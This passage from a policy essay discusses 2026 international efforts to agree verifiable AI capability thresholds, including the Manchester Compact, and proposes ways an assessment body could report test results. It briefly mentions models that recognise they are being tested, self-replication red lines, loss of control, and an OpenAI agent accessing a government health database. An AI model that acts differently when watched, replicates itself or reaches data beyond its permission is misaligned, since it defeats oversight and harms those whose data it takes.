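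The campaigners' request also became narrower. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published a year after the launch, three organisations asked governments to open negotiations on thresholds, which suggests that an agreement was still far away. They gave priority to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself. They wanted governments to start from the limits that companies already set on it and turn them into one common threshold that outsiders could verify. This is a sensible place to start, because several companies already have such a threshold. Negotiations would still be difficult, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds are so far apart.

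The Singapore Consensus is less ambitious and has been easier to agree on. Its first edition, in 2025, stressed the need for technical red lines or risk thresholds, but as a subject for research. The 2026 edition by Casper and Mindermann calls for better ways to measure risk, including tests that still work when a model recognises that it is being tested. Scientists from competing countries can support this because a better test does not oblige anyone to stop building anything. For the same reason, their agreement is weak evidence that their governments would accept a limit.

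### The initiatives of 2026

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, did not produce common thresholds. Brookings described a widening divide between the United States and China over that summer's summits.

After the Hugging Face incident, governments paid more attention to loss of control. In September, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which is available on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. Twenty countries and the European Commission had joined by the time it was published. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". By late October, 29 countries supported the call, according to Bello's *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (2026).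 She points out that a threshold can't trigger collective action if states have not defined it together and do not know when a model has crossed it.

Two days after the call, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Countries could probably agree on this quickly, because biological weapons are already illegal. But the ban would only cover a use of AI, so it would not define when a model is too capable to release. Amodei also asked for ways for states to assess the most advanced models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities.

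The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, responded very differently. President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports. Trump's government preferred an accord, described in Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026), under which companies police themselves. China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

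Even so, the United States and China agreed that same week to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The channel could be very useful, but only if the two sides agree on what to report. Three days earlier, Bengio had asked the Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents.

In November, nine countries and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, covering cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but the declaration contains no threshold. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and put testing tools in a shared repository. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Google or any Chinese developer.

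The signatories also recognised that existing networks can help make testing methods and results more comparable between countries. They named the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began as a network of national AI safety institutes. The network has no authority to decide which results are unacceptable.

| Attempt | United States | China | What it offers on thresholds |
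|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Signed | Attended but did not join | A plan to develop proposals by February 2025 |
| Norway and Finland's call, September 2026 | Not among the first signatories | Not among the first signatories | A possible institution to convene states after a crossing |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | Takes part | Takes part | Nothing in the announcement |
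| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | A common way to evaluate models, without limits |
| Manchester Compact, proposed November 2026 | Member of the G20 | Member of the G20 | Draft standards for discussion |

### The Manchester Compact

Britain will preside over the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and wants it to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced this on 30 November 2026. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

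- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

None of these is a threshold. The first is a goal that almost every government already shares and, like the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about "human intent", it does not specify how often a system may go wrong.

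Britain's AI Security Institute has promised to publish standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. If the standards require developers to prove that people can control a system, no one could release the most powerful systems for now. If they require only the best available methods, developers could comply by using methods that the institute itself does not trust.

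The G20 is a promising forum because it includes both the United States and China, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that Britain needs the support of both. But a text that both will sign may contain little beyond the guardrails. Britain plans to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It could do both at once, and applying a threshold at home would help it learn whether other countries could use it.

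### Why agreement is difficult

Testers cannot publish everything about how they check whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, because a detailed test can be a guide to the hardest steps. Secrecy about unreleased models is a separate problem. Bello cites a September paper by Bengio and others, who warn that companies will first use systems that automate AI research internally and that this could happen "without external visibility". A threshold that applied only when a company released a model would then apply too late. Even when governments write rules for AI, they may leave these models out. Bello notes that China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempted unreleased systems, although the draft had covered them.

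A country that stops at a threshold gives an advantage to any rival that secretly continues, so rival governments have a reason to delay agreeing to one unless they can check on each other. Their rivalry also affects who may test models. On 12 June 2026 the American commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. While such an order is in force, foreign governments, including American allies, cannot easily check the developer's claims about a model.

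Rivalry also affects the vocabulary. The US government has encouraged its partners to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and an executive order in September gave the two terms the same meaning. Bengio uses "superintelligence" for AI that is smarter than humans in all areas, which no current system is. Bello objects that if every AI system is already superintelligent, the word can no longer mark the point at which a system needs closer checks. Negotiators would have to agree on what the word means before they could use it in a treaty.

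*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, notes that companies test for dangerous capabilities voluntarily and without standardised coordination. Most governments could not repeat those tests. A country that has to rely on American, British or Chinese testers has good reason to hesitate before signing an agreement based on their results.

Countries that do not build AI share this need. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. At a summit in Barbados in November, participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports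 that he also urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year. Britain has offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which would help them but leave them dependent on Britain.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University found that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed the red line on self-replication. The Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and concluded that none had crossed it. Both groups were Chinese and used the same term, so politics does not explain the difference. Under a treaty, whether a company could continue its work might have depended on which group tested its models.

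Available tests are also becoming less reliable as models grow more capable. METR, which tracks how long a software task AI can complete, estimated about 17 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, but warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable. Governments therefore could not have used those tests to apply a treaty limit of 20 hours. Even a precisely worded threshold can fail to capture the intended risk. Anthropic acknowledged in April that one of its models met its weapons threshold "under a very literal reading" but did not pose the level of risk the threshold was supposed to capture, and rewrote the threshold the next month.

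Governments differ in how much danger they will accept in return for growth, medicine or military strength. Even governments with the same tolerance for risk might need different capability thresholds. Suppose two countries will each accept an average of 10 additional deaths a year from AI-assisted biological attacks, and face the same number of attempts. A successful attack would kill 1,000 people in the first country and 4,000 in the second, which has fewer hospital beds. The second country can therefore accept only a quarter of the increase in attackers' chance of success that the first can. But a pathogen could come from anywhere, so a strict threshold at home would protect the second country only if other countries adopted it too.

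Funding, shared laboratories and secure access for inspectors could reduce the problems with secrecy, testing and verification. They would also make rivalry easier to manage, because a government that can check on its competitors has less reason to fear cheating. Even with better testing, governments would still differ in how much risk they are willing to accept.

### Three possible roles for an assessment body

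The International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel could help by naming thresholds themselves, reporting whether models have reached thresholds that others set, or supplying common measures and letting governments choose the level.

Having the UN Panel name thresholds would be the fastest option. Governments would have specific limits to accept or reject, proposed by experts who do not work for AI companies. But this would break the Panel's rule against making recommendations and confirm the American suspicion that the Panel wants to regulate. More importantly, biologists and computer scientists have no special authority to decide how many deaths are acceptable. Governments that disliked the thresholds could dismiss the science along with them.

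Reporting whether models have reached thresholds set by others would fit the existing mandates much better. For example, the Panel could write that a model had met OpenAI's Critical level without endorsing that level. An institution that convened states after a model crossed a threshold would need someone to provide this kind of information.

Reports that used the companies' thresholds would have the same faults as those thresholds. If a company raised its threshold, the assessment body would have to report that a model no longer exceeded it, even though the model had not changed. An assessment body is also too slow to issue warnings. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after warning that the model might have reached the Critical level, and an annual report would probably have missed the whole period. Government institutes with continuous access to the models are better suited to issuing warnings.

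The third role is the best of the three. Suppose testers run an agreed simulation of a cyberattack 40 times and the model succeeds in 6. The best estimate of its success rate is 15%, with a plausible range of about 6% to 30%. The assessment body publishes this, along with the conditions of the test and the reasons to doubt it. Three governments with different limits would read the result differently:

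| Highest success rate the government accepts | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| 5% | The model is over the limit |
| 20% | The test cannot settle it |
| 40% | The model is under the limit |

Governments can set different limits and still rely on the same evidence. Compute thresholds already work somewhat like this. The EU and California chose figures that differ by a factor of ten, but both count training operations, so a developer can easily tell which rules might apply to it.

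The body could also calculate what a chosen limit implies without taking a position on whether the limit is right. In the earlier pathogen example, a government that would tolerate 100 additional deaths a year could let a model raise attackers' chance of success by at most 0.02 percentage points.

Experts still exercise judgement when they supply measures. If they test how much a model helps novices but not how much it helps trained biologists, they have chosen which danger to look for. They would also have to replace tests as models became too capable for the old ones. Neither assessment body has its own laboratories, so the institutes' network could do the testing and the assessment bodies could review its methods.

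Governments might also welcome the measurements but never choose a limit, as they did after Seoul. The assessment body could not force them to choose one, but it could publish a table of the limit each government had adopted for each danger, leaving a blank where a government had none.
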